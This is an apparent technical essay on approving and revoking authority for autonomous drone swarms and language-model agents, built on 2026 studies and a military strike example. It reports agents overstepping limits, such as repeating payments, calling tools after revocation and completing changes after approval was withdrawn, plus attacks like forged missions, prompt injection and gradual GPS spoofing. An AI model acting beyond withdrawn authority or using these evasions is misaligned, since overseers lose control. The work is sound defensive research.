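AuthGuard-R starts from a mission that a human has already signed, but in a swarm defending a coast, the software may have to assemble the mission while a threat approaches. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, August 2026) presents a design for this that uses Topic-Based Communication Space Petri Nets (TB-CSPN). A Petri net describes a process as steps that can happen only when the right tokens have arrived. The tokens in this design are unsigned items of data, including sensor reports, each with a timestamp and a lifetime.

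The August paper contains no measurements. These came in a follow-up, for which Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle facing a small intruding drone. The vehicles ran real autopilot software inside a simulated world. A mission develops as follows:

1. Radar reports a possible drone, and a radio receiver reports a likely control signal. Each interpretation lasts 4 seconds.
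2. If the two agree and are no more than 3 seconds apart, the software creates a candidate target, which also lasts 4 seconds.
3. A camera confirms a flying object. If this happens within 3 seconds of the candidate, the software creates a confirmed threat, which lasts 10 seconds.
4. A human supervisor authorises a response to that target. The authorisation lasts 15 seconds.
5. If the threat and the authorisation are valid at the same moment, the software creates a mission, which lasts 10 seconds.
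6. The dispatcher sends the nearest drone to intercept and the ground vehicle to observe.

Each interpretation keeps the timestamp of the original observation, so slow processing cannot make old evidence look fresh. But candidates and threats get new timestamps, so a threat based on a two-second-old camera image still lasts the full 10 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues know how to correct this but postponed the change because it would have altered all their measurements.

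Each of the eleven configurations was run 20 times. In the normal scenario, every run produced a mission, on average 12.2 seconds after the first observation. Nearly all of that time passed while the intruder flew into range of the other sensors. The software added almost no delay, and the supervisor was a script that answered instantly.

The software was supposed to refuse to form a mission in three other configurations, where the sensors disagreed, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor said no. It formed none in 60 runs, 20 per configuration, though a failure rate of up to about 16% in each would still be compatible with these results. The supervisor's refusal was the most demanding case because the software confirmed the threat about 43 times per run.

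In the 40 runs where the intruder came from the far east or from behind, the fixed camera never captured it and no mission was produced. This left the coast undefended, even though the refusal was correct.

Borghoff and colleagues also delayed the supervisor's answer. With delays of 5 and 10 seconds, every run still produced a mission, but with 20 seconds none did. The camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds, and the last confirmation remained valid for another 10, so the supervisor had roughly 18.5 seconds to decide. Keeping threats valid for longer would give the supervisor more time but would also let the swarm act on older evidence.

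### One approval, many missions

Releasing a mission does not use up the supervisor's authorisation, so while it remains valid, each new confirmation of the threat can release another mission against the same target. At about 43 confirmations per run, one authorisation could release dozens of missions.

This choice makes sense because the intruder keeps moving, and the supervisor shouldn't have to approve every update to its position. But in an early version of the simulation, it caused a crash. The dispatcher ignored missions with numbers it had already received, but each re-released mission had a new number, so the dispatcher kept assigning the task to whichever drone was nearest. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, and both drones flew to the same point and collided. Their safety systems didn't prevent the collision because each drone's only proximity sensor was a single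 forward-facing beam, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side.

Borghoff and colleagues fixed this by having the dispatcher assign each target only once. The authorisation itself is still reusable, so any other component that acts on missions needs a similar rule. Suppose D-7 carries two munitions and the major approves one strike on a radar. Without such a rule, if D-7 releases a munition but the report gets lost, the next confirmation of the target could release the other one.

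Making the approval single-use would prevent this, but an agent can still repeat an action if it is issued a new token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent with a user's approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. The server has recorded only that the first token was used, so it issues a new one, and the agent sends another $500.

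Researchers ran 10,152 trials with three families of language models to measure how often agents repeat a request. Each trial ended with some uncertainty about whether the action had worked. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of all trials, and in 58% of trials where the acknowledgement was lost. A server that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for all 4,036 repeats.

Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token:

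1. When the user approves an action, the server stores one record for that approval, with the number of permitted uses.
2. Before acting, a program must reserve a use. If two programs try to reserve the same use, only one succeeds.
3. The program sends the action with a fixed key. If no reply comes, it tries again with the same key, and the recipient recognises the repeat.
4. When a receipt arrives, the server marks the use as complete.

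The method prevented every duplicate in the tests and took about a millisecond per action. An ordinary server-side record with the same rules did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not from a special token. The recipient must also recognise repeated keys, and duplicates returned when Xu and colleagues removed that ability.

The two kinds of approval suit different jobs:

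| | Reusable until it expires | Single-use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target moves | The software can send an updated mission | Updates must count as part of the same use, or the supervisor must approve again |
| An acknowledgement gets lost | A retry may repeat the action | A retry finds the existing record |
| Supervisor's workload | One approval for the whole period | One approval for each action |
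| What it requires | Later components that recognise the same target | A lasting record and a recipient that recognises repeats |

For D-7, a reusable approval seems right for following or photographing a target, and a single-use one for releasing a munition. The release mechanism could store the record itself, so the check would work without a radio link. The major should also name one drone in the approval, because drones out of contact can't share a count.

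Makers of software agents have not agreed on what one approval should cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 deployed systems that pause to ask a human. Devin, a coding agent, asks a human to approve its plan and later the finished changes, while the command-line agent Gemini CLI asks when it needs wider permissions.

### A forged mission and a compromised worker

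In the swarm's full design, each vehicle also carries an analogue circuit that can block dangerous commands even if an attacker controls the software. The simulation replaces the circuit with a separate program, which Borghoff and colleagues tested against several attacks, running each at least ten times.

In one attack, a forged mission went straight to the dispatcher, skipping the supervisor. The dispatcher accepted it because nothing in the message proved where it came from. The safety program stopped the drone about six metres from a building in every run, but it would not have stopped a forged order to photograph a clinic from a safe distance, the kind of action AuthGuard-R is meant to reject. Signed missions would therefore be a valuable addition to the swarm.

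Another attack took over the worker, the program that turns a task into flight commands. At first the worker was responsible for obeying the safety program's veto, but the compromised worker ignored it, and the drone hit a building in all ten runs. Borghoff and colleagues then put an independent gate between the worker and the autopilot, and there were no collisions in ten runs. This is good evidence for the rule that an enforcement point must be the only path to the action.

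They also froze the safety program's clock. The program then did not detect that its sensors had stopped reporting, and kept using their last readings. An expiry time has the same weakness, because a token that expires at 14:30 stays valid while the clock is stuck at 14:29.

In the simulation, the safety program ran on the same computer as everything else, so only a hardware test could show whether the analogue circuit would survive an attack on the whole machine.

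### Asking another robot for help

In the swarm, a central dispatcher hands out tasks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, study robots that make requests of one another, as D-7 might when it wants D-8 to photograph the bridge from another angle. They separate the authority involved into parts:

- **Request:** D-7 may ask D-8 for a photograph.
- **Execute:** D-8 may take it, after checking its own policy. Being asked does not oblige it to comply.
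- **Override:** D-7's request may interrupt what D-8 is doing. The settings range from never, through raised priority, to full interruption or emergencies only.

A further setting determines whether the robots must record the exchange.

Authority does not pass along a chain automatically. If D-7 may ask D-8 for help and D-8 may ask a ground robot, D-7 still may not ask the ground robot. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar default for a person's consent to a robot's actions. Its consent record lists the permitted actions, place, time window and any exclusions, and forbids further delegation unless someone has explicitly allowed it.

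The rule leaves a gap because D-7 can send a request to D-8, which can then make its own permitted request to the ground robot. Each request is valid on its own, so D-8 could become a confused deputy. To prevent this, the ground robot must be able to identify who started the chain, and its policy must take that into account.

Qin and colleagues tested the design with four simulated robots in five indoor scenarios, such as delivering a package through a locked door. The simulation covered messages and decisions but not physical movement. They compared it with a central controller and with a design that splits each robot into four agents, running each design 100 times:

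| | Federated robots | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Conflicts over authority, per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Actions that broke a policy, per run | 0.40 | 1.66 | 3.34 |
| Runs that needed a human | 14% | 32% | 19% |
| Time to reassign a failed task | 3.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The federated design looks best on most measures, but Qin and colleagues built all three systems and acknowledge that the comparison favours the federated one. In one scenario, the central controller gave the same robot two jobs at once in 85% of runs, which a competent scheduler would avoid. The federated robots also carried out about 40 actions per 100 runs that had failed a policy check, a rate that would be unacceptable for a weapon.

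The design may also suit armies poorly. Qin and colleagues note that a military commander may deliberately override the decisions of individual robots, and that the checks could cause unacceptable delays. If the major orders D-7 out of area B to make way for a helicopter, D-7 should not be able to queue the order.

### The missing commander

No commander took part in any of these experiments. The operator's mission in AuthGuard-R was ready before each trial began, the swarm's supervisor was a script, and Qin and colleagues simulated the human interventions.

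That matters most for the swarm, whose supervisor has about 18 seconds to decide. Borghoff and colleagues cite a study by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones. When Borghoff's team fed their simulated swarm forged sensor reports of a nonexistent drone, the software confirmed the threat in every run, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission.

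Little research on human operators fits this decision. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) recruited members of the public online, showed them a five-minute instructional video and asked them to identify the colour of a drone that had disappeared. This can show how swarm size affects attention, but not how an officer would decide whether to intercept something. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, is more relevant. It criticises earlier laboratory work for relying on brief encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas, and a supervisor who can only approve or deny a mission faces a similarly restricted choice.

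Borghoff and colleagues plan to replace their script with a console for human supervisors and measure the supervisors' response times and workload. The test should include forged threats, because a supervisor who approved everything within two seconds would score very well on speed.

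## Withdrawing authority from an agent that is already acting

When the major cancels D-7's flight at 14:12, the captain's token is still valid for another 18 minutes. A cancellation message would end the photography within seconds if the radio works. Without radio contact, D-7 will stop before the token expires only if a rule already on board makes it stop.

### Leases and revocation lists

Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease is permission to rely on a copy for a fixed term. Before the server changes the file, it has to get each leaseholder's agreement or wait for its lease to expire. A computer that crashes or drops off the network can therefore delay a change only until its lease expires. Longer leases need fewer renewals but cause longer waits.

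Issuers usually revoked certificates by publishing a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates, at intervals. In 1998, Ron Rivest argued that such lists were unnecessary in most cases. He thought that whoever relies on a certificate should decide how recent the evidence that it is still valid must be, and that the holder should supply that evidence, most simply by obtaining a newly issued certificate.

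*Provable Authority* (2026) applies much the same principle to agents. A signature and an expiry time cannot show that nobody has revoked a credential since it was issued, so the checker also needs a live status check or a recent signed statement of the credential's status. The maximum age of that statement depends partly on the risk. For D-7, a ten-minute-old statement might be enough to use the camera, while using the release mechanism might require one from the last ten seconds.

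In 2001 Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified what a revocation can mean. They found three independent choices, which give eight kinds of revocation. Suppose the major withdraws the captain's authority to use D-7:

- **Propagation:** does D-7 also lose the permission that the captain passed on to it?
- **Dominance:** if a lieutenant, whose own authority comes from the major, has given the captain the same permission, does the major's revocation override that grant too?
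- **Resilience:** does the major merely delete the grant, so that somebody can issue it again, or impose a ban that defeats later grants?

The order "Cancel the captain's authority" leaves all three questions open. With a helicopter on its way, the major wants the most thorough answer to each. If the captain is only going off shift, the major may want D-7 to finish its flight.

### How long a token should last

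Suppose D-7's token lasts L minutes, and the server at headquarters replaces it only when it expires. The major revokes D-7's authority at a random moment, but the message does not reach D-7, and the server refuses the next renewal. The revocation is equally likely to fall at any point in the token's life, so D-7 keeps its authority for another L/2 minutes on average and L minutes at most.

Replacing tokens early avoids gaps between them. If the server replaces each token at half its lifetime, D-7's current token always has between L/2 and L left. The average time a token stays valid after authority is withdrawn rises to 3L/4, and the maximum stays at L.

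Clock error and the time needed to finish an action add to that maximum. With a ten-minute token, a clock that is 20 seconds slow and an uninterrupted 40-second video, D-7 could still be filming 11 minutes after the revocation.

Now suppose instead that nobody has revoked anything, but D-7 loses its link for 15 minutes, starting at a random moment. The table gives the cost in working time, and the number of renewals for a force of 200 agents:

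| Lifetime | Replaced | Authority after revocation: average, maximum | Average working time lost in the outage | Renewals per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | At expiry | 30 seconds, 1 minute | 14.5 minutes | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | At half-life | 45 seconds, 1 minute | 14.25 minutes | 24,000 |
| 10 minutes | At expiry | 5 minutes, 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| 10 minutes | At half-life | 7.5 minutes, 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2,400 |
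| 60 minutes | At expiry | 30 minutes, 60 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 200 |
| 60 minutes | At half-life | 45 minutes, 60 minutes | None | 400 |

With one-minute tokens, D-7 is idle for nearly the whole outage. With 60-minute tokens replaced at half-life, it works throughout the outage but may continue for an hour after the major has revoked its authority. Ten-minute tokens are mediocre both at keeping D-7 working and at stopping it promptly. The renewals are a smaller problem, since 24,000 an hour is about seven a second, though that could still be too many for a slow radio link that all 200 agents share.

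Renewing tokens more often allows shorter token lifetimes, but no schedule can bring them below 15 minutes if D-7 must be able to work through a 15-minute outage. D-7 must always have at least 15 minutes left, which requires 30-minute tokens if they are replaced at half-life and 16-minute tokens if they are replaced every minute. If the major revokes D-7's authority just as the link fails, D-7 receives nothing, as in a harmless outage. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it will keep working for 15 minutes after the revocation.

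The staff can still set different lifetimes for different permissions. Permission to release the munition could expire after one minute without contact and permission to take photographs after ten, while permission to fly home could remain valid indefinitely.

Time is also a poor measure of the damage a fast agent can do. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) multiplies an agent's request rate by its token's lifetime. A person making one request a second can make 60 requests on a 60-second token, while a program making 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin instead proposes a token that is good for a fixed number of uses, after which the agent has to ask for another.

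In Parakhin's simulation, a revoked agent with a limit of 50 uses made 50 unauthorised requests, compared with 6,000 for one with a timed token. Sending out the revocation immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five time steps to arrive and the agent made 100 requests in each. These results mostly follow from the numbers chosen for the simulation, and repeated runs were identical. Immediate revocation can also stall if the server waits for every agent to confirm, because one may be offline.

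A use limit does little to restrain a slow agent. D-7 could wait a week before taking its 50 permitted photographs, so its authority also needs an expiry time. A use limit is also inadequate for the munition, because even one unauthorised use is unacceptable.

### Heartbeats

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that work only while the agent's parent keeps confirming them. JAUS consoles had to repeat their control requests in a similar way, but without signatures. If the captain's tablet is the parent and D-7 the child, the scheme works like this:

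1. Every ten seconds, the tablet signs a short message containing the number of the current ten-second period. This is the heartbeat.
2. When D-7 requests a photograph, it attaches the latest heartbeat and signs the whole request with its own key.
3. The onboard PDP checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old by its own clock.

The captain can stop D-7 just by stopping the tablet. No cancellation has to arrive, and the PDP needs only a stored public key and a clock. The authority ends within 40 seconds (the 30-second limit plus one ten-second interval), plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

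In a live test, five language-model workers kept calling tools after the program directing them had stopped. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for nearly an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Deochake also gave a worker an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. The worker kept trying, but the check blocked all ten attempts.

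Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure comes from comparing 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

A heartbeat is in effect a 40-second lease that any verifier can check, so the trade-off still applies. In a 15-minute outage, D-7 would lose its permission within the first minute. For planned disconnections, the tablet can sign heartbeats in advance, each usable only around its own time. If D-7 flies behind a hill with 30 minutes' worth on board, a cancellation may again take half an hour to take effect. Deochake recommends signing only enough to cover a small multiple of the normal 30 seconds, which would be too short for a long outage.

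Ordinary packet loss matters much less. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, the check wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because several heartbeats in a row must go missing before the check refuses a request. But the simulation treated each loss as independent, whereas a hill or a jammer blocks all the heartbeats in a row.

If D-7's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the authority can last 70 seconds, and if it runs more than 30 seconds fast, every heartbeat looks stale. A thief who obtains the tablet's signing key can keep producing heartbeats until the verifiers receive a message to reject that key.

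A heartbeat also proves only that the tablet is running. If the captain is wounded, the tablet will keep confirming D-7's authority unless the designers require the captain to press a button every few minutes.

### Cutting one grant and leaving the others

An agent can hold the same permission from two people. Suppose the captain and a lieutenant, both with authority from the major, have each authorised D-8, and D-8 has passed a task to a ground robot. If the captain then withdraws authorisation, a system that cancels everything below the captain would stop D-8 and the robot, although the lieutenant still needs both.

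Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result by treating grants as links in a network:

1. List every agent that a chain of valid grants connects to the major.
2. Remove the withdrawn grant.
3. Make the list again. Agents that have dropped off it lose their authority.

D-8 and the robot stay on the list because they still hold authority through the lieutenant. In replayed language-model workflows, this method kept all 320 shared agents that still had an independent grant, while cancelling everything downstream kept none. Having each organisation cancel only the grants in its own records leads to the opposite mistake. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed from one organisation to another, that approach missed at least one agent.

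If the captain and the lieutenant withdraw their grants at the same time, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find both times that D-8 still has the other grant, so it will leave D-8 running with no authority. The program has to remove both grants before making the second list. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random networks, handling withdrawals one at a time missed agents in about 21% of cases.

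The method assumes that any one chain of grants is enough to authorise an action. If a strike needs approval from two officers, losing either approval should stop it, which requires a different calculation. The method also doesn't suit the helicopter case. The major wants area B empty no matter who authorised the flights, and changing the area's status to "closed" does that directly.

Applying the three steps requires a record of who granted what to whom. A list of current permissions is not enough, as *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows with pairs of histories that lead to identical current permissions. In one history, the major authorises the captain, who authorises D-8. In the other, the major has also authorised D-8 directly. If the major then withdraws the captain's grant, D-8 has to stop in the first history but may continue in the second.

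The researchers gave four open-weight language models short extracts from the event logs of such pairs, then asked whether an action was still allowed. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. The models got between zero and two of 16 pairs right. When the software also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16.

The low scores are weak evidence about the models' reasoning, because a short extract can leave out the grant that decides the case. In a related test with GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two histories were identical, so no reader could have told the histories apart. The result is still a good reason not to let an agent rely on its own summary of earlier events to know what it may do. An exact record is small enough for ordinary software to keep outside the model. By the paper's formula, recording one permission among 200 agents takes about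 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes.

Choi and colleagues also distinguish two rules for grants that lose their support. Under persistent revocation, such grants stay on record and revive if the support returns. Under cascading revocation, the system deletes them. If the major relieves the captain at 14:10 and reinstates the captain at 14:20, D-7 automatically regains its permission under the persistent rule. That is convenient for photographs, but the captain should probably have to issue the grant again for the munition.

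### When a revocation is finished

The major's screen may report that D-7 has received the cancellation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages, and receipt is only the third:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender queues a signed message.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges it.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores it.
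- **C4:** every enforcement point applies it and confirms.
- **C5:** no forbidden effect occurs during a stated period.

On D-7, the radio could acknowledge the message and the flight computer could store it while the PDP kept using an old list of cancelled tokens.

The researchers reproduced this fault on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four enforcement points, and the researchers blocked one receiver's path to its four. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, yet 112 of 225 test calls still took effect. That count was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. It reflects how the researchers divided the calls between receivers, so it doesn't show how often such faults happen in practice.

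They also let a language-model agent work freely on file and database tasks and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the enforcement points, the agent made 31 further calls, and the system refused them all. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The agent made fewer calls in the first case partly because agents tend to give up sooner when their calls are refused.

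Fully enforcing the cancellation on D-7 does not stop tasks that D-7 has already delegated to other agents. For example, D-7 might ask D-8 at 14:10 to photograph the bridge at 14:20. D-8 will still take the picture even if D-7 acknowledges the cancellation, stops and lands.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a condition they call root-scoped quiescence, in which nothing can act any longer on one particular withdrawn authority. Reaching it takes three main steps:

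1. **Cut:** the system retires the captain's authority, so nobody can issue new grants under it.
2. **Fence:** every point where an action takes effect, such as D-8's camera, starts refusing requests that depend on the retired authority.
3. **Account:** the system traces every task, token and message that was already on its way, and records what happened to each.

A small experiment shows why the fence is necessary. A worker program had already scheduled an action when the cancellation arrived. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went ahead in both runs. The action also went ahead with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system blocked it in both runs. The full suite has only 17 cases, which ran on local test software with harmless records, so it tests the protocol's logic but provides little evidence about real services.

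The system then returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent, or indeterminate. If D-8 is behind a hill, the verdict is indeterminate and stays that way however long the major waits. This frustrates anyone who has to clear a helicopter to enter area B, but it is more useful than a screen that changes to "stopped" after a timeout.

The design also closes a gap in the network method. If the captain cancels an order but D-8 still has the lieutenant's permission, D-8 may continue the task only after a new decision that the lieutenant's authority covers that task. Otherwise D-8 could keep carrying out the cancelled order by relying on the lieutenant's permission.

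### Copies and restored backups

A program can be copied along with its token and allowances. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two modified successors. If each inherits the grant, together they can spend 200. If somebody revokes the original agent's authority while one successor is offline, that successor's descendant may later present the old grant as if it were still valid.

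Restoring a backup causes a similar problem. Suppose D-7's software crashes at 14:15 and restarts from a copy made at 14:00. The copy has no record of the 14:12 cancellation, and its filming allowance is back to five minutes even if D-7 had already used four.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger kept outside the agents. It gives each version of an agent a new identity, even if the code is identical to an earlier version's. When an agent splits in two, the ledger divides the remaining allowance between them and retires the original in the same step. A restored version needs a new authorisation and does not get its spent allowance back. The implementation gave the expected answer in all 32 test decisions under two set-ups. On D-7, the ledger would have to be stored where restoring the software cannot overwrite it, such as on a chip with a counter that only goes up.

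Keeping keys in secure hardware also helps, since a copy of the agent on another machine cannot sign anything. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) also destroys an agent's keys when the organisation's login service revokes its access, though the signal to destroy them still has to arrive. If the secret belongs to an outside service, the owner must also revoke it there. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that retiring an instance does not erase an old copy that is still running or cancel the token it holds.

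### Authority that shrinks out of contact

Military links may fail for hours or weeks, so short leases alone are impractical. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes loading each machine with what it needs before the mission. A cache holds identities and credentials, and a separate store holds policies. Representatives of the command, the lawyers and the safety staff all sign the package, which sets out what the machine may do alone. Its authority then shrinks in steps the longer it goes without contact:

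| Time since last contact | Still permitted |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 24 hours | Everything in the signed package |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sensing, classifying and reporting, but not recommending an attack |
| 48 to 72 hours | Passive sensing and status reports |
| Over 72 hours | Protecting itself and sending a location beacon |

Reducing permissions in stages is better than setting one expiry time because the most dangerous permissions expire first. But the default times suit neither of Campbell's examples. Drone missions of 8 to 12 hours would end before the first reduction. Ground sensors that may be out of contact for weeks would stop sensing after three days, although the design is intended for long disconnection. The staff can change the thresholds, and D-7 would need thresholds of minutes instead of days.

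The schedule also depends on the machine's clock. An enemy who captured the machine and turned the clock back could restore expired permissions, so Campbell requires hardware that detects tampering and counters that cannot go backwards. A machine without such hardware should start with minimal authority and need human approval for anything consequential.

If a failed battery resets the clock to a date before the mission began, the machine enters a safe mode. It stops acting autonomously, accepts manual control if any is available and waits for recovery. A sensor on the ground can do that, but D-7, in the air with no link, would have nobody flying it. A safer design would borrow more from the Simplex architecture, an older approach that Campbell cites as a model for the software that monitors for abnormal behaviour. Simplex switches from a complex controller to a simple one that engineers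 have already verified as safe. D-7's simple controller would have to be able to fly it home and land it.

Campbell gives engineering estimates for the whole design, including about 15 milliseconds for each set of checks, but built no prototype.

### Actions already under way

A revocation often arrives in the middle of something. Zhu and Wang treat any action accepted before the fence as a historical fact, and undoing it as a separate task that needs its own authority. The staff therefore have to decide in advance, for each type of action, at what point it becomes too late to stop and what should happen after that. For D-7 at 14:12, the answers might be:

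| Under way | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Recording a video | Stop recording and keep what exists for the investigators |
| A report waiting to be sent | Check permission again before sending |
| A landing | Finish it |
| A munition in flight | Steer it away, if it can be steered |

The report waiting to be sent is easy to overlook. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that delayed operations can remain pending after the approvals under which an agent prepared them have ended. D-7 might have had permission to write the report at 14:11 but not to send it at 14:13.

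It would be dangerous for the major's revocation to remove every permission connected with the strike, because that would include permission to steer the munition away. The permission to abort must remain in force after the permission to attack is withdrawn.

Sometimes the commander only wants to pause an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates "suspended" from "retired", so that staff can halt an agent without deleting its identity or records. It suggests that events such as a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential or an unusual pattern of calls should trigger a revocation. Many of these will be false alarms, so suspending the agent first seems sensible if it can pause safely.

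If D-7 responds to the cancellation by hovering where it is, it stays in the helicopter's path. The major needs to withdraw permission to photograph and at the same time order D-7 out of area B. That order creates an obligation, which an expiring token cannot impose. The ground vehicle carrying the wounded soldier is a harder case, because halting on the road could kill the passenger. A revocation should therefore name the behaviour that replaces the cancelled task. When authority expires during an outage, D-7 does not know why the link went silent and has to fall back on a default that somebody chose before take-off.

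An enemy can exploit that default. If 200 drones depend on 40-second heartbeats, a minute of jamming ends all their missions, and if they all then fly home by the same route, the enemy knows where to wait for them. Letting authority for low-risk actions last longer makes the attack less useful, because a short spell of jamming would disable the munitions but leave the cameras working.

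## Establishing the facts on which permission depends

D-7 can hold a valid token, under a policy that nobody has withdrawn, and still act wrongly because the policy decision point (PDP) has the wrong facts. Suppose the major has authorised D-7 to strike a radar mounted on a truck in area B. The facts can fail in four ways:

- **False:** an enemy transmitter imitates the navigation satellites, and D-7 reports a position inside area B when it is two kilometres outside.
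- **Stale:** the radar's last recorded position is 40 seconds old, and the truck has driven off.
- **Overtaken:** every fact is right when the PDP returns "permit", but a bus stops beside the radar before the munition leaves the drone.
- **Unrecorded:** D-7 takes twenty permitted photographs of a checkpoint, which together reveal when the guards change. No attribute records what the series is for.

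A missing attribute is easier to handle than these four cases, because a well-written policy denies the request when a required value is absent. In the four cases, the PDP has a value for everything it checks.

### A false position

The navigation receiver can sign each reading with its own key and include the source and the time of measurement. Nobody can then alter the reading on its way to the PDP or substitute one from another drone. But the signature does not show that the position is true, because the receiver will also sign a false one. *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that when machines share evidence, a fingerprint can show that a set of records has stayed the same, but it does not create authority or freshness.

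To catch a false reading, D-7 needs a second source that the same attack does not affect. An inertial sensor estimates position by adding up the drone's own movements, without any radio signal. If the receiver's position jumps two kilometres in a second while the inertial estimate moves 20 metres, the PDP should reject the reading.

An attacker who falsifies the position gradually is harder to detect. Inertial estimates drift, so the comparison needs a tolerance that widens with time, say by 30 metres a minute. An attacker who shifts the reported position by 25 metres a minute stays within that tolerance, and after 20 minutes D-7 is 500 metres from its reported position. Matching camera images of the ground to a stored map could expose the error, though not over water or through smoke. A second source adds little if it depends on the same signal as the first. If D-7 also sets its clock from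 the navigation satellites, one attack may falsify both position and time.

Ordinary measurement error can be handled more cleanly, with a conservative rule described in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* that authorises an action only if it would be acceptable in every state the machine might be in. If area B is a square two kilometres wide and the position may be off by 200 metres, D-7 may act only in the inner square, 1.6 kilometres wide, which is 64% of the area. An error of 500 metres leaves 25%, and an error of one kilometre leaves nothing. The rule does not protect against a receiver that reports a false position with a small margin of error.

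### A track that is 40 seconds old

At 15 metres per second, a truck travels 600 metres in 40 seconds. The same delay is harmless for the position of a bridge, so each attribute needs its own age limit:

```
maximum age = tolerable error / highest plausible speed
```

If the major accepts an error of 30 metres, the truck's position is usable for two seconds. The munition then takes 30 seconds to reach the ground, so it needs its own sensor to follow a truck that keeps moving. The position's age has to be counted from the moment of measurement. In the swarm simulation, a processing step gave old evidence a new timestamp, which would make any limit on age ineffective.

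The major learns little from a plain "deny" about what to do next. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, separates refusals by whether the evidence fails its integrity check, the evidence is too old, or the decision takes longer than the physical situation allows. On D-7, a forged track calls for an investigation, an old track for another look, and a late decision for a faster check or an earlier request.

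Permission to observe again should be separate from permission to act again. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that control devices, gives the example of a heater that acknowledges a command while the temperature reading is out of date. The system can authorise a new reading without authorising more heating. Likewise, if D-7 has released a munition and the report is missing, it may check the radar again but may not release another munition.

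### From the check to the action

Fresh facts can change between the PDP's answer and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting, which shortens the gap but does not close it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested the alternatives on three small software services. Each defence faced 24 cases, half of which it should have refused:

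| Defence | Unauthorised actions, out of 12 | Of these, authority lost after the first check, out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 3 |
| Second check, then action | 9 | 3 |
| Check and action in one step | 0 | 0 |

The second check in this test covered only the resource, which explains some of its failures. In another test, the check also covered the approval and detected every withdrawal made before it ran, but none made afterwards.

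In the one-step method, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorisation, the service locks its record, checks the authority, makes the change and then unlocks the record. Nobody can withdraw the approval while the record is locked. During the check, the service must find one complete justification, which includes a live approval, current values for the facts the approval depended on, and an exact match with the requested action.

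A single approval must be both live and valid for the target's current position. Suppose the major approves a strike on the radar beside the bridge. The radar moves to a farm, and the major approves a strike there, then cancels that second approval but forgets to cancel the first. A program that checks the two conditions separately will find a live approval, the one for the bridge, and an approval that matches the radar's current position, the one for the farm. Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers a strike at the farm.

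Santos-Grueiro shows this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, but other gaps between approval and action have occurred in real products. In 12 of 17 security faults that the makers of three software agents had fixed, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a later change, such as somebody rewriting a script after the user had approved running it.

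The agents themselves were poor at noticing lost authority. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and the researcher then withdrew one or the other during the task:

| Unauthorised completions, out of 36 | No signal | Notice sent | Status available on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

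Sending a notice helps, but the approval may end after the agent has read its last message, so the service still has to check that the approval is in force.

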